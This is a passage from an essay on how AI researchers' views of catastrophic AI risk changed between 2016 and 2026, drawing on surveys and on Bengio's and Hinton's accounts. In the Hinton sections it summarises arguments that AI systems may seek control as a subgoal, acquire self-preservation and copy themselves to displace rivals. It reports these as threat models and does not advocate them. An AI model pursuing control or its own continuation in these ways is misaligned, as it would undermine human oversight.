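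Most of the rise may have come earlier. Zhang and colleagues already found 68% in autumn 2019. They had rewritten the definition, describing safety broadly as work to make AI systems robust, trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and warned that the new wording might account for the increase. But AI Impacts went back to the old wording in 2022 and got almost the same figure, so the definition probably made little difference. In that case, opinion had shifted three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was still releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Russell's *Human Compatible* can't explain the shift either, because it came out around the time the survey closed.

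Researchers who supported safety research did not necessarily fear extinction. In the 2019 survey, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of only 2%. Respondents ranked biased criminal justice software, unsafe self-driving cars, failures of critical systems, loss of privacy and mass surveillance highest among the issues that companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years. Many of the 68% who supported safety research may have had these problems in mind. Respondents cared less than the American public did about value alignment, defined in the questionnaire as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

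### Which arguments gained ground

The question about Russell's problem is a better test of whether researchers had come to accept the arguments themselves. The questionnaire summarized his 2014 case, including the objective that leaves out variables people care about, the machine that acts to keep itself running, and the story of King Midas. Respondents then rated how important, valuable and difficult the problem was.

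| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem, or not an important one | 30% | 18% |
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 63% | 40% |
| More valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 8% | 27% |
| Harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% |

(The 2016 table has "important" where later ones have "very important", so the wording may have changed slightly.)

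Respondents in 2022 found the argument more convincing than respondents in 2016 did. Both surveys showed respondents the argument, so the change cannot simply mean that more people had heard of it. Still, when the 2022 respondents compared the problem with others in AI, more of them thought it less valuable to work on than thought it more valuable.

Opinion about an intelligence explosion changed little. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents also assessed the argument that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems did nearly all research. The share who thought this argument likely or quite likely to be right was 29% in 2016 and 33% in 2022.

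Researchers became more willing to believe that a capable machine might have a bad goal, but hardly more willing to believe that it would suddenly surpass everyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the experiments that followed it had dealt with bad goals and not with an intelligence explosion. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if reading that literature changed researchers' minds. But researchers who trained agents would also have seen objectives go wrong in their own work, and could have reached the same conclusion without reading any of it.

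The 2023 answers about what some leading AI systems would be like in 2043 show a similar split. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the journal paper, reported that 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The median respondent gave less than even odds to only one of the eleven listed traits, "take actions to attain power", which is close to what Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

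Expectations about capabilities don't easily explain the rise in support between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date for even odds of HLMI moved by only one year. Forecasts for most of the individual tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016 had moved later. The share of respondents who thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022. Because the HLMI date barely changed, it was about six years closer in 2022, but this seems a weak reason for so large a rise in support.

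### After ChatGPT, timelines shortened and risk estimates did not rise

By October 2023 the researchers had used ChatGPT and GPT-4, and some of their most eminent colleagues had warned that AI could cause human extinction. The year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

Grace and colleagues calculated the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from individual estimates. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within each of three set periods. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If one person sees an 80% chance by 2040 and another sees a 20% chance, the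 average reaches 50% in 2040, although neither would have given 2040 as their own 50% year.

The result depends a good deal on how the question is put. In 2023, people asked to give a year for a set probability put even odds on HLMI within 17 years, while people asked to give a probability for a set year put even odds on it within 34. A separate group was asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, and put even odds at 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published curves also depend on judgement calls about how to fit and average the answers. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the dates. Even the group that gave probabilities in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the two groups combined had in 2022, and the date for automating every occupation came forward by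 48 years.

The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, back to its 2016 level, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%. These estimates should have gone up if shorter timelines had made researchers more afraid of catastrophe.

Some of the fall may be due to people dropping out of the 2022 survey. Only 73% of respondents finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and 559 of the 738 answered this question. If unworried people were more likely to drop out, the 2022 mean of 14% is too high. But dropouts cannot explain the whole fall, because the mean would have been about 10.6% even if all 179 who didn't answer had said zero.

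Answers to two questions that asked directly about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, show no clear change. The mean probability that AI advances in general would cause such an outcome was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. The mean probability that a failure to control AI systems would cause it was 20.5% in 2022 and 19.4% in 2023. About 150 people answered each question in 2022, too few to exclude a rise or fall of three or four percentage points. The means are well above the medians for the two questions, 5% and 10%, because a minority gave very high answers.

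Researchers could have grown more alarmed without raising their risk estimates, because none of the questions that Grace and her colleagues repeated set a deadline for the catastrophe. A researcher might give HLMI a 5% chance of ending in disaster whenever it arrives. If the year by which that researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving moves from 2060 to 2047, the answer is still 5%, but the danger is thirteen years closer. Feigenbaum, Ng and most of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll had set the risk aside because they thought it was far off. If they changed their minds about that, the change would have shown up in these surveys mainly as a shorter timeline.

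Respondents showed little alarm in their other answers, however. In 2023, 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Respondents also rated eleven worrying scenarios. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern, behind false information, the manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous groups and bias. The prominent researchers who spoke about extinction in spring 2023 had changed their views more than the typical author at these conferences had.

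Opinion may have changed since 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 it was still describing the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That looks like a large increase from the 35% in 2023, though the questions differed.

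These surveys are better evidence of what researchers believed than of what was going to happen. Even the shortened timelines of 2023 were too long in at least one case. Respondents thought that AI would need about 27 years to have even odds of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million prizes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. In November 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

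### Changed minds or new people

The percentage could have risen without anyone changing their mind, because machine learning grew so fast that the people surveyed in 2022 were mostly different from those surveyed in 2016. AI Impacts found addresses for about 4,271 people in a random half of the 2021 authors, which implies about 8,500 in all, compared with 1,634 in the 2015 group. Even if all of the 2015 group had still been publishing at the two conferences in 2021, they would have made up less than a fifth of the total.

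If support for safety research in this fifth had stayed at 49%, the overall figure would still have reached 68% with 73% support among the newcomers. So the entire rise could have happened without anyone changing their mind.

In 2022, AI Impacts also sent the same questions as before to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys, so that it could compare each person's old and new answers. Its account of the 2022 survey described this "matched panel" but gave no results from it. Those results would probably be the best single piece of evidence on whether researchers changed their minds before ChatGPT.

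The evidence on whether newcomers brought the concern with them is indirect. If they had, junior researchers should have been more worried than senior ones. In 2023, seniority made little difference to the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, which counts somewhat against the idea. But that question was about risk, while the increase had been in support for safety research.

Even if the survey results changed because new researchers replaced older ones, the early academic work could still have had an influence. A student who entered the field in 2018 found safety workshops at the main conferences, a list of respectable research problems and perhaps a supervisor with a grant, none of which had existed five years before. The early work would then have shaped the views of new researchers without much changing those of older ones. This matters for 2023 because the people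 whose change of mind made news that year were among the oldest in the field. The median respondent to the 2016 survey was six years into their career. Yoshua Bengio and Bart Selman are both on the list of 2023 participants who agreed to be named, but they were only two of 2,778 respondents.

A more basic limitation is that the first survey, in May 2016, came nearly two years after *Superintelligence* and more than a year after the Puerto Rico letter. If either had changed opinion quickly, the survey's results would already have reflected the change.

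The only roughly comparable earlier figures are Müller and Bostrom's. The 29 highly cited AI researchers in their survey gave an average probability of 8% to an existential catastrophe and 13% to a lesser bad outcome, compared with 9% and 14% in 2016. The surveys defined HLMI differently and 29 people is a tiny sample, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it does not support the idea that the book and the letter made AI researchers much more pessimistic in the first two years after publication.

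### Criticism of the surveys

Headlines about the 2023 results in January 2024 mostly reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president, had read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already expected doom. Some told respondents to assume that HLMI would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He said that, given this assumption, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing "a careful risk analysis".

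Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam had answered the survey and regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, and suspected that the donors' concerns had shaped the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that Grace's team had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, leaving junior researchers and people keen to be heard to respond.

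Grace defended the subject of the questions, saying it was worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers saw an existential risk. She pointed out that she had also written a long list of counterarguments to the case for extinction. In 2025 she answered the methodological complaints at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Each respondent got $50, so that people without strong opinions would take part.

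Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, and about 10% called it a particular interest. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or something comparable was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Grace accepts that activists may well have been more likely to respond, but they did not produce the 5% median.

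This answers the suspicion about who took part. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich's complaint, and may even strengthen it. Someone who can't remember thinking about a question has not done a careful risk analysis, and a reply of 5% may only mean "I can't rule it out". People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. In another study, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when they were first shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, and notes that those who had thought more about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. She concedes that it is unclear how many respondents meant literal extinction, because the questions also covered a permanent loss of human power.

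Dietterich's point about the assumption of HLMI applies to only one kind of question. The direct questions about extinction did not make that assumption, and their median answers were as high or higher. Margaret Mitchell was right about seniority, at least in the early surveys. In 2016, respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents. In 2019, too, respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents.

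Most of these objections apply to the level of concern that the surveys found. They weaken comparisons between years less, because a question that inflated answers in 2016 should have inflated them about as much in 2022. A comparison would be misleading only if the wording began to affect people differently or a different kind of person began to respond. The second possibility is hard to rule out because the response rate fell from 21% to 15%. Still, it seems safer to rely on the rise of about twenty points in support for safety research than on the 5%.

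### Private concern and public silence

Some language researchers already took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously before ChatGPT was released. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 36% of 327 language researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 5% of those invited took part, and respondents could call a catastrophe plausible without thinking it likely. But the question did not mention superintelligence, so they did not have to assume it to agree.

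Other groups were less worried. Also in 2022, participants in a forecasting project estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Of 216 computer science professors polled in 2023, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic.

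In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents said that people's worries about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, yet 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. At least one respondent in eight must have held both opinions. A researcher who shares a worry but thinks that most people who voice it are confused has a good reason to keep quiet, which helps to explain why so little of the concern was public. This would fit the view that reputation held experts back.

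The surveys may have weakened that reason slightly. Grace wrote that people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that the answers disproved this. By 26 May 2023, four days before the statement on extinction, AI Impacts could list articles citing the 2022 results in the *New York Times*, *The Economist*, *Vox*, *Politico* and Bloomberg. AI Impacts, a small organisation with an early grant from FLI, had supplied the standard evidence that concern among AI researchers was common, and had collected it before ChatGPT was released.

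## 2023: why senior researchers changed their minds

After ChatGPT, the typical respondent to the AI Impacts surveys expected human-level AI sooner but did not think catastrophe more likely. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton reacted much more strongly, and both have described how they changed their minds. We can partly check their accounts because other people recorded their views from 2015 and 2019.

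### Yoshua Bengio

In autumn 2023, Bengio told Lovely (*Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*) that he had first come across the idea of existential risk from AI about ten years earlier. He then supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was very worried about it, but Bengio "didn't really pay too much attention". He assumed the danger was so far off that nobody could do much about it, and that AI would bring great benefits first.

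Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* made Bengio take AI risk more seriously. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay written a few months after the 2023 shift, he recalls reading a preprint of the book. He understood the argument about misaligned machines intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was on a good path, as long as governments banned lethal autonomous weapons and regulated against discrimination. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current systems, so safety measures seemed hard to design in advance. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he continued with his own research.

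This matches what he wrote on Facebook in October 2019, when he accepted much of Russell's argument but said that superintelligent machines were "not for tomorrow".

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical, because the system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Bengio thought neural networks lacked this ability, and he had argued in his papers that they needed new ingredients to acquire it. Yet OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had also spent over two years on his own method, which might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

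His concern grew over the winter and spring. He realised that anyone could cheaply turn a harmless language model into a harmful one with a little extra training. AutoGPT, a program that made a chatbot pursue goals on the internet, showed how easily people could build agents. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio told Lovely that Russell's book and the shorter timeline went together like "one plus one equals two", though the two beliefs combine more like a product. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that people would lose control of human-level AI. If the chance of such AI arriving within twenty years is 5%, the danger over that period is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the chance of arrival rises to 90%, the danger rises to 9%. But if the researcher is sure that people would keep control, the danger stays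 at zero however soon the AI arrives. Bengio said that five or ten years earlier he might have answered that "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want", but the book had made him doubt that.

Bengio is the best example of a leading deep learning researcher whom the early academic work influenced. The influence shows in his essay, where he retells a story about Leo Szilard, thanks Krueger, and asks "what if we succeed?", a question Russell had raised in his 1994 textbook. But *Human Compatible* did not alarm him when he read it. Without the book, he might have reached the same position a few months later, since he looked for work on AI safety in 2023 anyway, though much of what he found would have come from the same group of researchers.

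Bengio has since reorganised his career around the problem. He led the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence for governments. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build an AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The idea resembles the "tool" AI that Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2012.

### Geoffrey Hinton

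Hinton had worked on neural networks since the early 1970s without fearing them. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its world-destroying AI was a neural network, because the film made the technology look promising. According to Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile, he thought his research might take a century to produce results.

In May 2023, as he left Google, Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He now saw a significant chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He had given a reporter the same example in 2015, when he expected AI no sooner than 2070. His view of the control problem had hardly changed in eight years, but he had cut his estimate of the time left from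 30 to 50 years to 5 to 20.

Hinton usually gives two reasons for the new estimate. One is that language models could explain jokes. He had said for years that this would take a long time, because a system has to understand a good deal to see why something is funny. In early 2023 he tried a joke of his own on PaLM, a Google language model, and it explained the joke correctly. (Google had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release.) In Rothman's version, the model is ChatGPT and the joke is "Fox News is an oxy moron". ChatGPT explained that the joke called Fox fake news and, once Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", that it also compared the channel to an addictive drug.

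His other reason is more technical. He said on a podcast that ChatGPT had changed the public's mind, but that his own changed when he realised that digital intelligence has an advantage brains cannot match (The Singju Post, 2025).

### Why digital systems might learn better than brains

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights. During training, the computer works out for each weight a small change that would reduce the network's errors. Digital hardware can run exact copies of a network on thousands of machines, and each copy can read different text and work out its own changes. The copies then average their changes, and every copy applies the average:

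new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) ÷ *n*

Suppose one copy trains on medical records and would raise a certain weight by 0.04, while another trains on contracts and would lower it by 0.02. Both copies instead raise it by the average, 0.01, so they remain identical and each has learned from both sets of documents. In the simplest form of training, each step gives exactly the same result as training a single copy on all the documents, but *n* copies take a fraction of the time.

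This works only if a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so a physicist's connection strengths would be useless in a student's head. The physicist has to produce sentences instead, and the student's brain has to change its connections so that it might have produced the same sentences.

| | Digital network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge | Copies average their changes | One person speaks or writes, and another learns from it |
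| Amount shared | About a trillion bits per exchange, for a trillion connections | About 39 bits per second of speech |
| When the hardware fails | Another machine can run the same weights | The knowledge is lost |
| Power | High | About 30 watts |

Hinton gives the figure of a trillion bits in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, and Bengio puts the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would have to talk without a break for more than 800 years to pass on that much.

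Hinton came to compare digital and biological computation while looking for ways to run neural networks on cheap analog hardware. Such hardware uses far less power because it exploits the quirks of each individual device, much as a brain does, but a network trained on one device cannot run on another. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware unless a younger device slowly learns to imitate the older one's outputs. He set this out in a public lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, and concluded in the abstract (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023) that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation. Digital systems can also use backpropagation, the standard method of calculating changes to a network's weights, which scales better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

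The argument is convincing about how fast machines can share what they learn, but less so about intelligence in general. A chatbot may hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, but it has to be trained on vastly more text than a person ever reads, so a brain seems to learn more from each example. People also pool their knowledge through books and universities, though slowly.

The argument is mainly a reason to think that machines are unlikely to stop at the human level, and Bengio used it that way. In 2015 he suspected that a wall of complexity might keep machines from going much beyond people. In his 2023 essay he cited Hinton's Cambridge lecture and wrote that AI systems built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman because of their hardware.

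None of the facts behind the argument were new. Companies had been training networks on many machines at once for about a decade, and in 2014 Bostrom had listed the ease of copying software among AI's advantages. Hinton probably gave these facts more weight in 2023 because language models had begun to produce impressive results. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said the models know about a thousand times as much as a person, despite having far fewer connections than a brain.

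### Where Hinton's other arguments came from

The advantage of sharing explains why machines might become smarter than people, and Hinton uses subgoals to explain why they might cause harm. A system that carries out complicated tasks has to set itself intermediate goals, and he expects it to find that more control is useful for almost any task. He told Lazarus about a baby who keeps dropping a spoon for its mother to pick up. The baby is learning to control her because control makes everything else easier. He also worried that if several AI systems could copy themselves, the one that made the most copies would displace the others, and being kind to people might not help it do so.

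Hinton's argument about subgoals is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis with new examples. Hinton could have worked it out himself, since AI researchers had spent decades writing programs that set subgoals. He could also have picked it up from Bostrom, who spoke at the same meeting as Hinton in 2015, or from one of the many people who repeated it.

Hinton gives earlier writers only general credit. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he mentions an early 1950s remark by Alan Turing implying that people would be finished once machines became smarter. In the 2025 podcast he said that other people had recognised the risk twenty years earlier and that he had been slow to see it. He named no book or paper from 2014 to 2019 in either the Nobel interview or the one with Lazarus. In May 2023 he told a reporter that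 he had expected Eliezer Yudkowsky to be crazy but decided after listening to him that he was not, though by then Hinton was already alarmed.

Hinton talked regularly with his colleague Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, and described him as "quite concerned". He did not say that Sutskever had persuaded him.

Fear for his reputation seems to have had little influence on Hinton. He had spent decades on neural networks while most of the field thought they were a waste of time, and he said in the Nobel interview that he was very good at ignoring other people's opinions. His employer may have constrained him more. He told Lazarus that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some extent, and that he wanted to be able to say what he believed. But in a June 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh, he said he had left Google because he was old and had used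 the occasion to warn people. He chose to focus on the existential threat because many people were still calling it science fiction.

He has never claimed a precise estimate of the danger. In 2023 he reluctantly gave Lazarus a figure of 50%, reasoning that someone with two alternatives and little understanding should split the probability evenly. That rule is unreliable, since dividing the future into three outcomes instead of two would give each a probability of one third. By 2025 he often said 10 to 20% and called it a gut feeling.

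Hinton was still warning people about AI in autumn 2026, when he briefed US senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems' main concern was to "achieve whatever goal you give them", not people's well-being. In November he told Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, that humanity might turn out to have been better off without AI. But he had become somewhat more hopeful that people could design systems that care about them, according to a profile by CEOInterviews.

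### Douglas Hofstadter and Nicholas Carlini

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist whom Melanie Mitchell had quoted against Russell in 2019, became frightened as well. He had known for decades about predictions that machines would overtake people. In 2000 he organised a public debate at Stanford, with speakers including Ray Kurzweil, on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity. He had thought that machines could in principle match human intelligence, but that this was so far in the future that he did not need to worry.

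As late as 2022, Hofstadter was writing about how clueless GPT-3 was. In a podcast interview in mid-2023, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought about it every day. He described a series of shocks over many years, from chess and Go to translation and finally language models. He mostly feared that AI would eclipse people and make them seem insignificant, while Russell worried about badly chosen objectives. Capable systems seem to have been enough to alarm Hofstadter, but his main fear was different from the one described in the early academic work.

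Nicholas Carlini, a prominent researcher on attacks against machine learning systems, is younger and had less history with the subject. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls that in 2019 he first heard a serious version of the idea that advanced models might lead to bad outcomes. OpenAI had just built the language model GPT-2 and invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss its implications. Carlini attended for Google because he thought OpenAI's caution was unreasonable and wanted to say so.

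Carlini still thinks he was right that GPT-2 was harmless, but "right for the wrong reasons". The model was too incompetent to do any damage, but the people who worried about its successors had seen something he had missed. Surprisingly, he had not come across the argument earlier, even though he worked on the security of neural networks, which is close to AI safety. By 2019, *Superintelligence* was five years old and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was three. The early academic work had evidently not reached everyone in the field.

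Carlini wrote the essay to persuade his 2019 self. He first argues that language models will become much more capable, and he tells readers who reject this that nothing else he says will convince them. He then describes harms that don't require superintelligence. A fraudster has to research a victim for hours or days to write a convincing personal email, so such attacks are profitable only against rich targets. A language model might do the same work in minutes for very little money, and it would never refuse or feel guilty. He makes similar arguments about surveillance, addictive content and unemployment.

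He considers extinction less likely than the other harms and expects it to come later, because a system able to kill everyone could first do many lesser kinds of damage. He admits that this reasoning fails if AI goes from roughly human to superhuman ability within days or weeks, though he doubts it will.

Carlini also thinks the extinction argument sounds so much like science fiction that many reasonable researchers he talks to dismiss nearer dangers along with it. If he is right, the books that made extinction the best-known AI risk may have delayed concern among some of the people they were meant to reach. His own change of mind owed little to them. He was not a neutral observer, since he wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. But working for an AI company gave him no obvious reason to understate what he had read.

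### Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton

LeCun was not persuaded, and in June 2023 he called the fear of an AI takeover ridiculous. He knew both the arguments and the technology well. He had been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, had argued about instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019, and was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building its own language models.

LeCun rejects both of the beliefs that Bengio combined. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and have no working model of the physical world. In 2024 he said they were not even as intelligent as a house cat. Language models have since advanced much further than that comparison suggested, but his view of them helps explain why GPT-4 did not frighten him.

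LeCun also thinks that people will be able to control whatever they build. In 2019 he said that nobody could usefully discuss the safety of autonomous machines without at least a rough design for one. He published a design in 2022 for a machine that plans by predicting the results of its actions and choosing those that best satisfy its built-in objectives. Engineers would fix these objectives, and the machine could not change them. He later described some of them as guardrails. Russell would answer that engineers might choose the wrong objectives.

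Hinton objects that intelligent agents will develop wants of their own. In the Edinburgh interview, he pointed out that engineers would have to give an intelligent robot in the world some sense of self-preservation to keep it from damaging itself, and he saw this as the start of a slippery slope. In 2025 he guessed that LeCun puts the chance of AI wiping people out at less than 1%, and he called both that position and Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom extreme.

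LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI systems with models of the physical world. He did not change his mind about extinction after leaving, which suggests that he had not just been defending his employer. He does have a professional interest in his own approach to AI, as Bengio has in LawZero.

LeCun understood the best models and was not alarmed by them. This does not show that the arguments for concern fail on their merits, because he never accepted that the machines they describe were close. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a better test of the arguments. In 2015 he already saw a real chance of human-level AI by 2030 and expected that people would not control it. Bengio and Hinton became alarmed when they accepted roughly these two claims, but Sutton was not alarmed, because he does not think it would necessarily be bad for machines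 to succeed people.

Lovely mentioned reports that Google co-founder Larry Page considered it "speciesist" to put humanity before machines. Bengio replied that Sutton had made the same argument and that it gave him "the creeps".

### How far to trust the accounts

People are often poor judges of what caused their own beliefs. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often report the most plausible cause rather than the real one.

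In 2023 the most plausible cause of alarm about AI was a widely discussed chatbot, which was also easy to remember. Hinton can recall asking PaLM about his joke, but few people could say when the idea of an AI takeover stopped sounding absurd to them. Ten years of hearing Krueger's worries, seeing safety workshops at conferences and reading colleagues' names on open letters might affect a person a great deal without leaving any single memory. Scientists may also prefer to credit a surprising result rather than a philosopher's book or a conversation with a friend.

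These factors should bias the personal accounts towards capable language models as the explanation. Bengio's mention of Russell's book is therefore stronger evidence that it influenced him, because he had read it more than three years earlier and it had not alarmed him at the time. Hinton named no book, but this is only weak evidence that none influenced him.

Hinton's story also varies. He sometimes says the model that explained the joke was PaLM and sometimes ChatGPT. In 2025 he gave the digital advantage alone as his turning point, but in 2026 he paired it with the jokes. He may be describing different parts of the same few months. He has been consistent about the timing, and he said again in a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post that he became nervous at the beginning of 2023.

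The older records support both men on the main point. Hinton in 2015 and Bengio in 2019 already accepted part of the argument about AI risk, but each said human-level AI was a long way off. Bengio now adds that he had looked away because it is painful to think that one's life's work might be destructive. That may be true, but a sincere belief that human-level AI would take decades or centuries would be enough to explain his calm in 2019.

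He warns that his current opinions may be biased too, and says people on both sides of the debate should examine their motives. Selection bias also affects which accounts exist. Journalists wanted to hear from famous researchers who had changed their minds. They had much less reason to ask the thousands of others who had used the same chatbots, and in many cases heard the same arguments, without changing theirs.

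## 2023 to 2026: the joint statements and their organisers

In April 2023 David Krueger argued in *New Scientist* that AI researchers played down the risk from AI for cultural and historical reasons, not because they had good counterarguments. The article opened with a scene at the White House earlier that year, when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth and the press secretary could not hold back her laughter. Krueger thought that after several rounds of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. Many had never learned the arguments for worrying, he wrote, and were quick to call the subject science fiction when outsiders raised it.

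Less than six weeks later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A letter calling for a pause in AI development had appeared in March.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

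Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk head the *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). Somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added false names, so FLI tightened its checks. By 31 March, FLI reported that more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives had signed, and the signature count later reached 31,810.

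FLI cited twelve works for its claim that AI could pose profound risks. Three are books by Bostrom, Russell and Max Tegmark published between 2014 and 2019, and others are about harms that language models already cause. For its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", FLI cited only two works, both 2023 reports on GPT-4. Some of its reasons for worry were therefore years old, but GPT-4 made them urgent.

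FLI also argued that a pause was possible by citing a precedent, since biologists had halted some recombinant DNA experiments before their 1975 Asilomar meeting. The chairmen of AAAI's 2009 panel had thought AI's situation very different from the biologists'.

### The extinction statement

Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement on extinction. He said the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers had feared discussing it would harm their careers. In his 2026 memoir, he recalls a more courteous response from 2016 onwards. Both accounts may be accurate, since researchers can be polite about a colleague's odd concern and still be afraid to share it.

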